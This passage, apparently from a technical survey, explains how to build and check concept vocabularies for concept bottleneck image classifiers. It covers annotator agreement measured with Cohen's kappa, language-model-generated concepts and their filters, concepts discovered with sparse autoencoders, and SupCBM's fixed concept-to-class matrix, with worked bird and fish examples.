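In *Relative Attributes*, Parikh and Grauman (2011) replaced yes/no labels with comparisons for attributes that vary by degree. Many faces are neither clearly smiling nor clearly not smiling, but people can often say which of two faces is smiling more. They learned a ranking function for each attribute from such comparisons. In its simplest form, the function is r(x) = w · x, where x is a list of numbers describing the image and w is a list of weights. If image i shows more of the attribute than image j, training pushes r(xᵢ) above r(xⱼ), and if the two show about the same amount, training pulls the scores together. The learned function can then rank all images by how much smiling they show, without anyone having to set a threshold for what counts as smiling.

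Such a score could serve as a concept in a CBM, but users would find it awkward to correct. They know what setting "webbed feet" to 0 means, but can't interpret a "beak length" of 1.7 without examples. An interface could show a few reference photographs and let the user place the new bird between two of them.

Ranking doesn't remove every kind of disagreement. Two people can rank the same dresses differently by elegance because they value different things. Ranking also doesn't help people judge size from photographs taken at unknown distances, since comparing the sizes of two objects is then no easier than measuring one. Parikh and Grauman took their training comparisons from orderings of whole categories, which ignore differences within a category, much as CUB's species labels do.

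*Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, a second paper by the same researchers that year, addresses whether a useful visual difference has a name at all. Their system looks for classes that the current attributes confuse and finds a boundary in the image features that separates them. It then uses the boundaries people have named before to estimate whether someone could name this one. If so, it shows a person images arranged from one side of the boundary to the other, and the person either supplies a word or rejects the proposal. This excludes differences that nobody can put into words, but it doesn't test whether a second person would apply the word to the same images, which needs a separate check.

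### What annotators do when they are unsure

CUB's workers could mark an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but a single mark covered a whole group of attributes, such as beak shape. Someone who chose "probably" for beak shape might have been undecided between two similar shapes or had no idea. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) collected more detailed answers by asking 89 people to go through all 28 groups for two photographs each, select every plausible option, and give each option a probability. A person who was sure that a beak wasn't rounded could now answer 70% dagger-shaped and 30% pointed.

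The 4,984 answers show some habits that a vocabulary builder can plan for. People rarely chose "buff", a pale yellow-brown, even when it fitted, so most would wrongly agree that a buff bird is not buff. The word is probably unfamiliar, and a plainer name or a colour sample could fix this. People also favoured 0 and 100, setting small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Collins and colleagues suspect they were saving effort by ticking few options and rounding up. When a wing was out of sight, some people still gave confident answers about its shape.

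The study may understate how reliable people are, for two reasons. About half the photographs were ones that several trained models had misclassified, so those were probably harder than average. Collins and colleagues also judged the answers against averages for the species, so someone who correctly described an unusual bird could be marked wrong.

Uncertainty also matters when people correct a model's concept scores. Collins and colleagues made such corrections using the original CUB answers and varied the probability assigned to "probably", which sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. Models trained only on labels without uncertainty handled uncertain corrections poorly, and including some uncertainty in the training labels helped. Concepts that people can judge with a plain yes or no avoid this problem.

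### Measuring agreement

The builders of a vocabulary can test an attribute before adding it by asking two people from the intended audience to label the same 100 images independently. Suppose they test "elegant" on photographs of dresses and "red crown" on photographs of birds. For "elegant", both annotators say yes to 30 images and no to 40. They disagree on the other 30, with each giving the only yes on 15. For "red crown", both say yes to 44 images and no to 50, and each gives the only yes on 3 of the remaining 6.

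The simplest measure is the share of images on which they agree, which is 0.70 for "elegant" and 0.94 for "red crown". But two people who answered at random would also agree on many images. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their overall rate of yes answers but ignored the image. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

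For "elegant", each annotator says yes to 45 images, the 30 shared ones plus 15 of their own. By chance, both would say yes with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 and both would say no with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, so the chance agreement pₑ is 0.505. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39, which means the annotators reached only about two fifths of the agreement possible beyond chance. The same calculation gives "red crown" a kappa of about 0.88.

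| Attribute | Both yes | Both no | Split | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| elegant | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.39 |
| red crown | 44 | 50 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.502 | 0.88 |
| purple belly | 1 | 95 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.942 | 0.31 |

"Purple belly", a third invented case, shows why raw agreement can mislead. It has the highest agreement of the three but the lowest kappa, because nearly all the agreement is about birds that obviously have no purple on them. Of the five birds that either annotator called purple, they agreed on one. Most of CUB's colours are absent from most of its birds, so a high percentage of matching labels can hide poor agreement about which birds have a given colour. A low kappa for a rare attribute may also be based on only a few images. Repeating the test on a set in which about half the images are likely to show the attribute addresses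 this problem.

On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch (1977), a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 is "fair" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect", but these bands are only a convention. The precision of a kappa estimate depends on the number of images. With 100 images, the 95% range is roughly 0.21 to 0.58 for "elegant" and 0.79 to 0.97 for "red crown". So 100 images are enough to separate these two attributes, but not to choose between attributes with kappas of 0.60 and 0.65.

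Checking the split images one by one can show why annotators disagree. The two annotators said yes to "elegant" equally often, so neither was simply stricter. They seem to have different ideas of elegance, and the builders would do better to ask what each one saw and use those features, perhaps "floor-length" or "plain fabric", as the concepts. If the same annotator had said yes on all 30 split images, the two might have shared an idea of elegance and differed only in where they put the cutoff. That pattern is likely for "long beak", and replacing that phrase with "beak longer than the head" could remove most of the disagreement. Where annotators disagree because a part is hidden, the builders can keep the same wording but need better photographs or a "cannot tell" option.

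An attribute must pass the outlining test as well as have a high kappa, because annotators can agree on an attribute just because they know the animal. Two people who both recognise raccoons, for example, would agree almost perfectly on "nocturnal".

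## Collecting candidate concepts and removing unsuitable ones

The outlining and agreement tests apply only to concepts that someone has already proposed. A classifier with 1,000 classes may need thousands of candidate concepts, more than most builders would write by hand. Builders can get candidates from experts, prompt a language model, match common words to images, or find patterns that a trained network responds to and then name them.

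Experts tend to supply the most checkable concepts. CUB's vocabulary and the clinical variables in Koh and colleagues' x-ray task exist because people already use them to identify birds or assess knees. Few tasks come with such a list. A knowledge graph, a database of facts linking words to one another, is easier to obtain, and Oikarinen and colleagues tested one called ConceptNet. It works best with common single words, so they had to look up "great", "white" and "shark" separately for "great white shark". On CIFAR-10, which has everyday classes, a CBM built from ConceptNet was about as accurate as one built from a language model's phrases. On CUB, its accuracy was 2.2%, compared with 74.3% for the language model version, because ConceptNet has no useful entries for a name like "Groove billed Ani".

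### Prompting a language model

For their label-free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 three prompts for every class, which asked in turn for:

- the features that matter most when someone has to recognise the class
- whatever usually appears near it
- its "superclasses", meaning the broader categories that contain it

They included two worked examples with each prompt, ran it twice to reduce the effect of chance, and pooled all the answers.

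The first prompt mostly produces parts and attributes, such as "bright orange color" and "a long, flowing tail" for a goldfish. The second produces surroundings. For a cardinal, it might list "a bird feeder", which a viewer can easily outline but which is evidence about the bird's location rather than the bird itself. The third explicitly asks for superordinate categories, so the candidate list includes words like "animal". For CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the first prompt.

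Later work has partly abandoned the third prompt. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) keeps the first two and uses GPT-4 to group the classes into broader categories in a separate step. The model then predicts these categories as labels instead of using them as concepts in its explanations. This doesn't keep every broad word out of the concepts, because a language model asked for a cat's features can answer "a furry animal".

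### Five filters and what they miss

Oikarinen and colleagues then applied five filters. Their appendix lists every phrase that each filter deleted for CIFAR-10, starting from 177 candidates.

| Filter | Deletes a phrase if | Examples deleted | Phrases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Similarity to classes | its similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | "a car", "vehicle", "animal" | 164 |
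| Similarity to other concepts | its similarity to a phrase already on the list is above 0.9 | "a street", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Presence in the images | its five highest CLIP scores average less than 0.25 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Detector quality | its trained unit matches CLIP's scores with a similarity below 0.45 | "a wheel", "a crew" | 142 |

The second and third filters compare texts using both CLIP's text encoder and an encoder trained on sentences. Only the fourth cutoff changes with the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues set it higher for CUB (0.26) and ImageNet (0.28) than for CIFAR-10, because CLIP scores are lower for CIFAR-10's tiny, blurred images.

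"Animal" was removed only because it was too similar to the class name "dog". No filter is designed to remove broad categories specifically, so the procedure can delete one and keep another. For example, the filters removed "a furry, four-legged animal" because that phrase resembled "a large, four-legged mammal", which stayed in the final vocabulary.

The filters also don't test whether a viewer can see the concept. "Legs" and "a wheel" are perceptual concepts, yet the filters removed both, presumably because CLIP or the new layer handled them badly on small images. Without the words in brackets, "white spots on the fur" has 22 characters and would have passed the length filter. Conversely, "good acoustics" passed all five filters in a CBM for Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, even though a photograph can't show how a hall sounds.

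None of this shows up in accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model was 86.3% accurate with all the filters and 86.6% accurate with none. On ImageNet, removing the length filter added almost a thousand concepts without changing accuracy. The filters do change the concepts a person reads in an explanation. For "automobile", the three largest weights in the unfiltered model were on "cars", "car" and "a car", while the filtered model relied most on "four wheels" and "a steering wheel".

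The vocabulary also depends on chance. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet concepts a second time, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the explanation for the same photograph could use rather different concepts.

Cutoffs also don't carry over from one kind of image to another. For chest x-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* allows phrases of up to 50 characters, sets both text-similarity cutoffs at 0.9, and keeps a phrase if its best match among the training images scores at least 0.2. Medical terms are long, and a different image-text model produces scores on a different scale, so builders need to read the deleted phrases for each new dataset.

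Filtering cannot add a missing concept. The ImageNet model misclassified a barn spider as a European garden spider, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to having no concept that distinguishes the two. They suggest that automatic generation would work best alongside a human expert.

### Selecting phrases that separate the classes

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou et al., 2022) replaces most of these cutoffs with a score that ranks phrases by usefulness. Its system, LaBo, also starts from GPT-3, but its five prompts cover only a class's appearance, including colour, pattern and shape. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences per class, and a smaller language model cuts them into short phrases. For example, "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest".

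LaBo then removes class names by matching text. For example, it replaces "orange dahlia" in a phrase with "flower", a broad word that does little harm when every class is a flower. Ambiguous names cause more trouble. GPT-3 described birds when asked about the flower "bird of paradise", so Yang and colleagues added the word "flower" to the prompt.

To choose phrases for a class, LaBo gives each possible selection C from the candidates S a score:

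F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c)

The first sum, over the selected phrases c, measures discriminability, meaning how unevenly a phrase matches the classes. The second, over all the candidates s, measures coverage, meaning how well the selection represents the whole list. The weights α and β balance the two.

To compute discriminability, LaBo averages the CLIP similarity between the phrase and the training images of each class, then divides by the total over all classes. This gives each class y a share p(y), and the shares add up to 1. Then

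D(c) = Σ p(y) ln p(y)

which is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. Suppose there are four classes and "red crown" has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its D is −0.94. "Feathers", with a share of 0.25 for every class, has a D of −1.39, so "red crown" scores higher. Real CLIP similarities differ much less between classes than in this example, but the ranking works in the same way.

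To measure coverage, LaBo finds the selected phrase closest in meaning to each candidate and adds up the similarity scores, written φ. Once "black wings" is selected, adding "dark wings" raises the total very little, whereas adding "forked tail" raises it a lot. LaBo builds the selection greedily, each time adding the phrase that increases F the most, until it has 50 phrases per class by default. F has diminishing returns, meaning that a phrase adds less to a larger selection than to a smaller one, so the greedy method is guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the best possible score.

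Discriminability is low for "animal", which matches many classes about equally. But it is high for a word like "feline" when only one class is a cat, even though that word practically names the class. A phrase can also score highly by closely matching a class other than the one it is meant to describe. In LaBo's CIFAR-10 model, one of the three highest-weighted concepts for "horse" was "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which describes a truck.

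The selection mattered most when training data was scarce. With one training image per class, average accuracy over 11 datasets was 63.0% with the full score and 59.2% with randomly chosen phrases. With all the training images, the figures were 85.7% and 85.1%. Picking the phrases most similar to the class gave lower accuracy than choosing at random in both cases, perhaps because the most similar phrases tend to repeat one another.

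### What people made of LaBo's phrases

Yang and colleagues also asked people to judge the phrases, which few builders of such systems have done. They took the five concepts with the most weight for each of 20 classes per dataset and showed each phrase to three annotators, who could mark it as non-visual, as nonsensical or as containing words they didn't know. A mark counted if at least two annotators agreed. On average, 4.8% of the phrases were non-visual, 8.0% were nonsensical and 10.2% contained unknown words.

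The 4.8% figure probably understates how many concepts are non-visual. The instructions gave a phrase about a lily's genus and family as an example of unknown vocabulary, so annotators had reason to put many non-visual facts in that category instead. For the "barbeton daisy", the three concepts with the most weight were a scientific name (which belongs to the dandelion), the city the flower is named after, and its membership of the daisy family. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3's knowledge of these flowers is largely non-visual. Annotators also marked some visual concepts as non-visual. They did this with "small and black" on CIFAR-10, most likely because they couldn't make out the blurred images.

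More worryingly, phrases in general could have large weights in the model and still, in annotators' judgment, fail to describe most photographs of their classes. Annotators looked at ten photographs of the class that each phrase was supposed to describe and, on average, picked 24% as fitting the phrase. They picked only 14% of the ten images that CLIP scored highest for the phrase.

The selection step made the second figure worse than choosing phrases at random, which gave 22.5%. Yang and colleagues explain that their score favours varied and specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match correctly. On ImageNet alone, selection improved both figures, so the effect depends on the dataset. A builder who selects for discriminability should have people recheck the selected phrases, because the most distinctive ones may not be the clearest.

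Human-written text was no better than GPT-3 as a source of concepts. Yang and colleagues ran the same procedure on Wikipedia sentences and on definitions from WordNet for the ImageNet classes. With all the training images, the three sources gave almost equal classification accuracy, but annotators found GPT-3's phrases more accurate and marked fewer of them as invalid. The human-written phrases were also closer to the class names in CLIP's vector space, probably because encyclopedia entries are written to identify their subject, which a concept should not do.

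### Building the vocabulary from images

GPT-3 can write that a passionflower is "found in some parts of Africa" because it doesn't base its answer on a photograph. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) works without the language model and uses images to choose which words to keep.

The program combines common English words into short phrases. An adjective and a noun make "red apple", and adding a relational word gives "made of white fur". Because each phrase has at most these three elements, the program can't produce a rambling sentence with several claims. It also discards any phrase that contains a class name.

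Next, for each class, the program picks the images that best match the class name from 200,000 unlabelled photographs. It uses CLIP to find the five phrases closest to each image and counts how often each phrase appears. It does the same for cropped and rotated copies, so that phrases describing small details can match. It then discards phrases with low similarity to the images or low counts. Finally, it matches the remaining phrases to labelled images of the class and keeps the ones that occur most often. For the passionflower, it keeps "purple center" and "symmetrical".

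He and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.6% over ten datasets when they used all the training images, slightly above LaBo's 85.2%. With one image per class, their system scored 57.8%, below LaBo's 63.0%. They note that a bird's black head may be hidden in the few images available, and their system would then miss the concept "black head", whereas a language model can generate it without any images.

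Their published examples are short and mostly visual. But for the polar bear, which ImageNet calls "ice bear", the top three concepts are "white bear", "white enclosure" and "white animal". The first nearly names the class, but it passes the check for class names because it doesn't contain the words "ice bear". The second describes a zoo. The third is a broader category plus a colour. Matching words to images removes facts about Africa, but it can't remove "animal", since CLIP should match that word to pictures of animals.

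He and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the phrases in the paper, and accuracy is a poor substitute for those judgments. When they removed every food word from a food classifier's vocabulary, its accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 86.3%. Unrelated words can evidently carry much of the information that the label predictor needs. Comparisons with random words examine this problem directly.

Captions are another possible source of concepts, since they usually describe what an image shows. But someone has to write them first, which requires some of the labour that the other automatic methods avoid.

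### Discovering concepts first and naming them afterwards

All the methods so far start with a phrase, which a network may or may not be able to detect. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with patterns that CLIP already detects and then searches for a word to describe each one.

To find the patterns, they use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of numbers in a longer form with most entries at zero. CLIP's image encoder describes each photograph with 1,024 numbers, and any one of them may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder turns these into 8,192 units and then tries to reconstruct the original numbers from them. If a is the original list, â the reconstruction and h the list of unit values, training minimises

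‖â − a‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the unit values, so the network learns to describe each image with only a few active units. Rao and colleagues trained the network on a large set of web images without using labels.

Each unit has its own vector, which the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction when the unit is active. This vector lies in the space that CLIP shares between images and texts, so Rao and colleagues compare it with the vectors of 20,000 common English words and name the unit after the closest word.

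Each unit is named after the closest word in the list, even when no word fits. Rao and colleagues show this by changing the list. Two of their units were both named "bridge". When they added more specific phrases, the names became "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of those kinds. Two units named "tree" became "christmas tree" and "tree in field" with a larger list, and "ornaments" and "branches" with a smaller one.

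The units didn't change in any of these cases, so a CBM built on them would have made the same predictions with the same weights. Only the words in its explanations would have differed. Someone who read "prague" in the explanation for a photograph of a bridge in France would conclude that the model had made a mistake, although the unit had responded correctly to the arches.

In a user study, 22 people rated 15 of these units and, for comparison, 9 of CLIP's original image features. For each one, they saw its assigned name and the 12 images that activated it most strongly, then rated whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described that concept. The autoencoder's units scored higher on both questions. Units whose vectors lay far from any word often had no recognisable concept, and some units had a clear concept but a poor name.

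The study is small, with five autoencoder units at each of three levels of closeness to a word, and Rao and colleagues recruited the participants internally. It also covers only each unit's strongest responses. A unit that responds most strongly to pictures of sleeping animals can respond more weakly to something else, and a user checking an ordinary photograph will often see these weaker responses.

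The resulting CBM reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.9% for LaBo and 67.5% for the label-free CBM, all with the same image encoder. An unrestricted classifier on that encoder reached 73.3%. But the units were too coarse for some tasks, and Rao and colleagues did not find concepts as fine as the body parts of birds. When they built a model to tell landbirds from waterbirds, the five concepts for landbirds were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic".

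Even these names were of some use in finding unsuitable concepts. In that model's training images, landbirds always appeared against land and waterbirds against water, so the model had learned to rely on the background. Rao and colleagues read the names of the ten concepts and removed those that didn't refer to birds. Accuracy on a test set with mixed backgrounds rose from 82.8% to 89.4%. A person could tell from the name "forest" that the model shouldn't use that concept, but couldn't have checked whether a photograph showed "clic".

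### Starting from a trained black-box classifier

Discover-then-Name depends on CLIP because it needs a space shared by images and words. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from any classifier already trained for the task. Both methods use a sparse autoencoder, but here it finds patterns that the classifier learned in order to tell these particular classes apart.

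Their naming step uses GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images. For each unit, they show the model ten images that activate the unit strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. They choose half of the second group to look similar to the first. If the unit responds to a red crown, the similar images might be birds of the same shape with black crowns, which makes it harder for the model to settle for the name "bird". The instructions forbid class names, and the program merges names that mean nearly the same thing.

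De Santis and colleagues treat each name as "only a hypothesis" about what its unit does, so they train a new detector for each named concept instead of using the unit itself. They train it on GPT-4.1's answers about whether the concept is present in up to 1,000 images. Even if the name was slightly wrong for the original unit, the new detector can still learn the named concept. One weakness is that GPT-4.1 is given, along with the name, 25 images that strongly activate the original unit. Its answers may therefore depend on something those images have in common that the name doesn't cover, and the user of the finished model will see only the name.

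They report that their CBMs were consistently more accurate than earlier ones when all the models used the same small number of concepts per decision. Their explanation is that concepts chosen in advance may not separate the classes, or may be impossible to learn from the available images.

Discovered concepts tend to predict well because a network already uses them, but they may not have short, clear names. Builders who choose concepts in advance have names from the start, though the concepts may predict poorly. If people are meant to check the vocabulary, a sensible compromise is to use discovery to find gaps in it. When a unit separates two spiders that the current vocabulary doesn't distinguish, someone can look at the unit's images and try to name the difference. If they can't, the unit should stay out of the vocabulary, as in Parikh and Grauman's system, where people could reject a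 visual difference that had no name.

### Filtering the candidates in order

The differences between the sources are easy to see in what they produced for birds.

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Experts (CUB) | red crown, striped breast |
| Language model (LaBo, for the arctic tern) | small white bird with a black cap; breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia |
| Common words matched to images (V2C-CBM, for the brambling) | black head, brown back, common bird |
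| Discovered patterns (Discover-then-Name, for waterbirds) | gull, ducks, beach, canoeing |

The last task was much coarser than identifying a species, so its row is not directly comparable with the others. Still, only the experts' list needs no filter for visibility or for broad categories. The following procedure runs the automatic filters before the tests for outlining and agreement, so that people have fewer phrases to judge.

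1. **Shorten and split.** Rewrite long phrases so that each makes one claim. Deleting them, as the 30-character limit does, loses good concepts along with bad wording.
2. **Remove class names and broader categories.** Check whether any class is a kind of the thing named. Text similarity can suggest phrases to look at but shouldn't decide.
3. **Merge synonyms.** Keep the wording that the intended audience knows best.
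4. **Remove what a viewer cannot outline.** One person can do a first pass by reading the list next to a few photographs of each class.
5. **Remove phrases that don't separate the classes.** A score like LaBo's can rank the phrases. It should come after step 4, because it can reward an invisible fact that CLIP associates with a single class.
6. **Test agreement.** Reword or drop the phrases with low kappa.
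7. **Test the detector.** Compare its scores with people's labels on new images, and drop a concept that it can't detect.

Suppose a language model has proposed ten phrases for the cardinal class in a bird species classifier. The outcomes of the last two steps are invented, because the real outcomes would depend on the annotators and the detector.

| Candidate | Decided at step | Result |
|---|---|---|
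| black feathers around the eyes and beak | 1 | Kept as "black face", which is shorter and makes the same claim |
| a cardinal's crest | 2 | Kept as "pointed crest", without the class name |
| songbird | 2 | Dropped, because a cardinal is a kind of songbird |
| crimson crown | 3 | Merged with "red crown" |
| loud whistling song | 4 | Dropped, because a photograph has no sound |
| beak | 5 | Dropped, because every species has one |
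| striking plumage | 6 | Dropped, because the annotators disagreed about what is striking |
| reddish-brown legs | 7 | Dropped, because the detector missed them in most photographs |
| red crown | 7 | Kept, having passed every step |
| cone-shaped beak | 7 | Kept, having passed every step |

Before training the final model, the builders should compare the surviving concepts for classes that look alike. The male summer tanager is red all over, so "red crown" fits it as well as the cardinal, but it lacks the cardinal's crest and black face. Those two features are on the list only because someone reworded the phrases describing them. A strict length limit would have deleted the phrase about black feathers, which has 39 characters, and a filter for class names would have deleted "a cardinal's crest". The shape of the beak would then have been the only concept in the vocabulary that distinguished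 the two species.

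## Building a two-level set of parts and attributes

"Pointed crest" and "black face" each name a part of a bird and say what it looks like. When a language model lists a class's features freely, it mixes such part-attribute pairs with songs, habitats and broader categories, and someone has to pick them out. For their system, SupCBM, Sun and colleagues ask for the pairs directly, using one prompt to collect the parts and another to collect descriptions of each part.

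They posted it as a preprint in February 2024. As of June 2025, its public record listed only the first version and no journal or conference, and the table of methods in Knab and colleagues' survey doesn't include it. Nearly all the evidence about how well it works therefore comes from its own paper.

### Prompting for parts and then for descriptions

Sun and colleagues ask a GPT model for five visible parts of every class, then for six descriptions of each part by its shape, colour or size, each limited to 40 characters. For a goldfish, the parts might include the tail and the body, and the descriptions of the tail might include "fan tail" and "forked tail". Each class gets up to 5 × 6 = 30 descriptions, so CUB's 200 species could produce 6,000, or fewer if some species share descriptions.

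The order of the prompts matters because a language model asked to describe the shape of a tail is unlikely to answer "feline" or "found in ponds". Naming the part also shows users where to look, as the question about belly colour did for CUB's annotators.

But the prompts omit patterns, which are useful attributes. Six of CUB's 28 attribute groups are about patterns, and "striped breast" is easier to check than most descriptions of size. The number of parts is also the same for every class, which suits fish better than the close-up photographs of skin lesions in HAM10000, one of Sun and colleagues' datasets. A lesion has few parts beyond its border and its centre.

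The prompts also don't ensure that the intended audience knows the words. They produced "slight dihedral shape", which would puzzle most lay viewers but, at only 21 characters, is too short for a length limit to remove. A builder could name the audience in the prompt, or have someone from that audience read the list.

In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to get visual concepts with a single prompt, which gives GPT-4o four photographs of a class and asks for short, concrete features "without abstraction or inference", each at most 35 characters. For the dogs in CIFAR-10, the answers included "floppy ears", "four legs", "a wagging tail" and "wet nose". The first two are good concepts, but a still photograph can't show that a tail is wagging, and CIFAR-10's images, at 32 pixels wide, are too small to show whether a nose is wet. Telling a language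 model to avoid inference evidently doesn't stop it from adding general facts about dogs, even when it is given photographs.

### Labelling each training photograph

Sun and colleagues use CLIP to decide which descriptions apply to a photograph, a step they call concept pooling. They take the five parts listed for the photograph's class, score each part's six descriptions against the image, and keep the two best matches for each part. Each training photograph therefore gets 10 concept labels.

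The labels depend on the image, so two photographs of the same species can have different labels, which is better than giving every crow the majority label for crows. Sun and colleagues show three black-footed albatrosses whose wings look different because of how the birds are holding them. The trained model ranked the dihedral description of the wing highest for the bird with spread wings, and "narrow" highest for the bird with folded wings.

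The procedure always keeps two descriptions per part, though, even when none fits. If the goldfish faces the camera and its tail is hidden, the photograph still gets two labels for the tail. If only one of the six descriptions is true, the procedure also keeps a false one. A minimum score or a "not visible" label would help with both problems.

CLIP also compares each phrase with the whole photograph. Knab and colleagues note that most CBMs represent the input as a single unstructured list of numbers, which usually supports only concepts about the image as a whole. Such a model has no separate record of the tail, so a high score for "narrow tail" might come from something else that is narrow. For the albatross with folded wings, SupCBM gave "narrow" as the top description of both the wing and the tail. Both parts may well have been narrow in that photograph, but the output would look the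 same if the model had detected something narrow without identifying which part it was.

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) addresses both weaknesses with an object detector that accepts text. For each phrase, the detector tries to draw a box around the matching part of the photograph. If it finds no match with enough confidence, the photograph doesn't get that label. Srivastava and colleagues also crop some training images to a single box, so that the model sees the part without the rest of the bird. A person can also check whether the box for "narrow tail" is around the tail.

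Differences between SupCBM's explanations also need careful reading, because Sun and colleagues display only the most probable description for each part. For three similar photographs of petunias, the model described the calyx (the green ring at the base of the flower) as having "pointed tips" in two and "five sepals" in the third. Sun and colleagues present this as a subtle difference that the model captured, but the three flowers may not have differed, since petunias normally have five sepals and a calyx can have both five sepals and pointed tips.

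### Adding up a class's concepts

SupCBM doesn't learn a label predictor. It uses a fixed table, which Sun and colleagues call the intervention matrix, with a row for each concept and a column for each class. An entry is 1 if the concept belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its concepts:

score(y) = Σ M(j, y) · p(j)

Here p(j) is the probability that the detector gives to concept j, and M(j, y) is the entry for concept j and class y.

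Suppose a small model has to tell goldfish from bettas, which are aquarium fish with long, trailing fins. It has five concepts, and "orange body" belongs to both classes.

| Concept | Probability | Added to goldfish | Added to betta |
|---|---|---|---|
| fan tail | 0.8 | 0.8 | – |
| round body | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
| veil tail | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
| slender body | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| orange body | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
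| **Total** | | **2.1** | **1.2** |

The model outputs "goldfish". A person who sees a long, drooping tail in the photograph can set "fan tail" to 0 and "veil tail" to 1. The totals become 1.3 for goldfish and 1.9 for betta, so the label changes to "betta".

The user has to make both corrections, because setting only "fan tail" to 0 leaves goldfish ahead by 1.3 to 1.2, even though no evidence of a goldfish's tail remains. The two tail shapes exclude each other, but the sum doesn't account for that. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) handles mutually exclusive concepts with a softmax, which makes their probabilities add up to 1. A two-level vocabulary suits this approach because it already groups descriptions by part, and an interface could let the user choose one tail from a menu. The builder would first have to check which descriptions are mutually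 exclusive, since a tail can be both orange and fan-shaped.

"Orange body" adds 0.7 to both totals, so goldfish leads by 0.9 with or without it. Any concept that both classes share, such as "tail" or "animal", also leaves the lead unchanged. Adding "tail" at 0.95, for example, would make the totals 3.05 and 2.15, and changing its score to 0 would not change the label. Shared concepts can still matter when there are more classes, because "tail" would count for both fish and against a jellyfish.

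The sum is easy to read, and users don't have to work out why a concept has a weight of 1.7 or −0.4. No concept counts directly against a class, either. The label-free CBM counted the absence of "a rosy breast" as evidence for a woodpecker, whereas a SupCBM explanation includes only concepts that the model predicts are present.

The drawback is that every concept counts equally. A birdwatcher may know that one mark settles the species and that the other features are only typical, but the matrix can't represent this. Equal weighting also limits the effect of a correction, because changing one probability moves the gap between two classes by at most 1. With the learned weights in the woodpecker example, correcting "webbed feet" from 0.95 to 0 moved the gap by 2.85. If a class with 30 concepts leads by 3 points, a user has to correct at least three of them to close the gap, even if the first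 correction would have convinced an expert.

Equal weights also make wording more important. If the language model wrote "orange body" for goldfish and "bright orange body" for bettas, the matrix would have two entries for what a person would see as one concept. A probability of 0.72 for one phrase and 0.66 for the other would favour goldfish for no reason visible in the photograph. Zhao and colleagues look for such duplicates by comparing how strongly CLIP matches each phrase to every training image, and they merge phrases whose scores rise and fall together. This catches synonyms that share no words, but it could also merge "webbed feet" with "flat beak" if the same birds have both, so a person should check the merged groups.

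### Classes without a concept of their own

Adding up positive concept scores can pick the wrong class when one class has all the concepts of another and more. Suppose the summer tanager's list is "red crown" and "red breast", and the cardinal's list adds "pointed crest" and "black face". For a photograph of a tanager, the detector gives these four concepts probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, in that order. Each probability is close to the correct value, but the tanager's total is 1.8 and the cardinal's is 1.95.

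The tanager can never score higher than the cardinal, because the cardinal's total is always the tanager's total plus a non-negative amount. Even if a user correctly sets "pointed crest" and "black face" to 0, the two classes tie at 1.8.

Sun and colleagues treat this case as harmless. They argue that if a class has no concept of its own, the two classes should get identical scores, so the model can't separate them by using information that the concepts don't express. A tie would be reasonable, since it reflects a gap in the vocabulary, but the scores are identical only if the extra concepts have probabilities of exactly 0. Detectors rarely output an exact 0, so in practice the class with more concepts scores higher and the user sees a confident mistake.

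With 30 descriptions per class, one class's list should rarely fall entirely within another's. A milder version of the problem is probably more common, because people recognise many things by what they lack. A harmless mole, for example, lacks the irregular border of some melanomas. The builder can solve this by describing what is visible in place of the missing feature. Giving the tanager "red face" and "yellowish beak", with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, raises its total to 3.3. For the mole, the builder can add "smooth border".

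Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply when they raised the cap on concepts unique to one class from zero to one per class, then levelled off after two. Their model learns its weights, so it doesn't have SupCBM's problem with subsets, but a class still benefits from having at least one concept of its own. Part of that benefit may arise because the detector for a concept unique to one class can succeed by recognising the class itself.

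### How much leakage the matrix prevents

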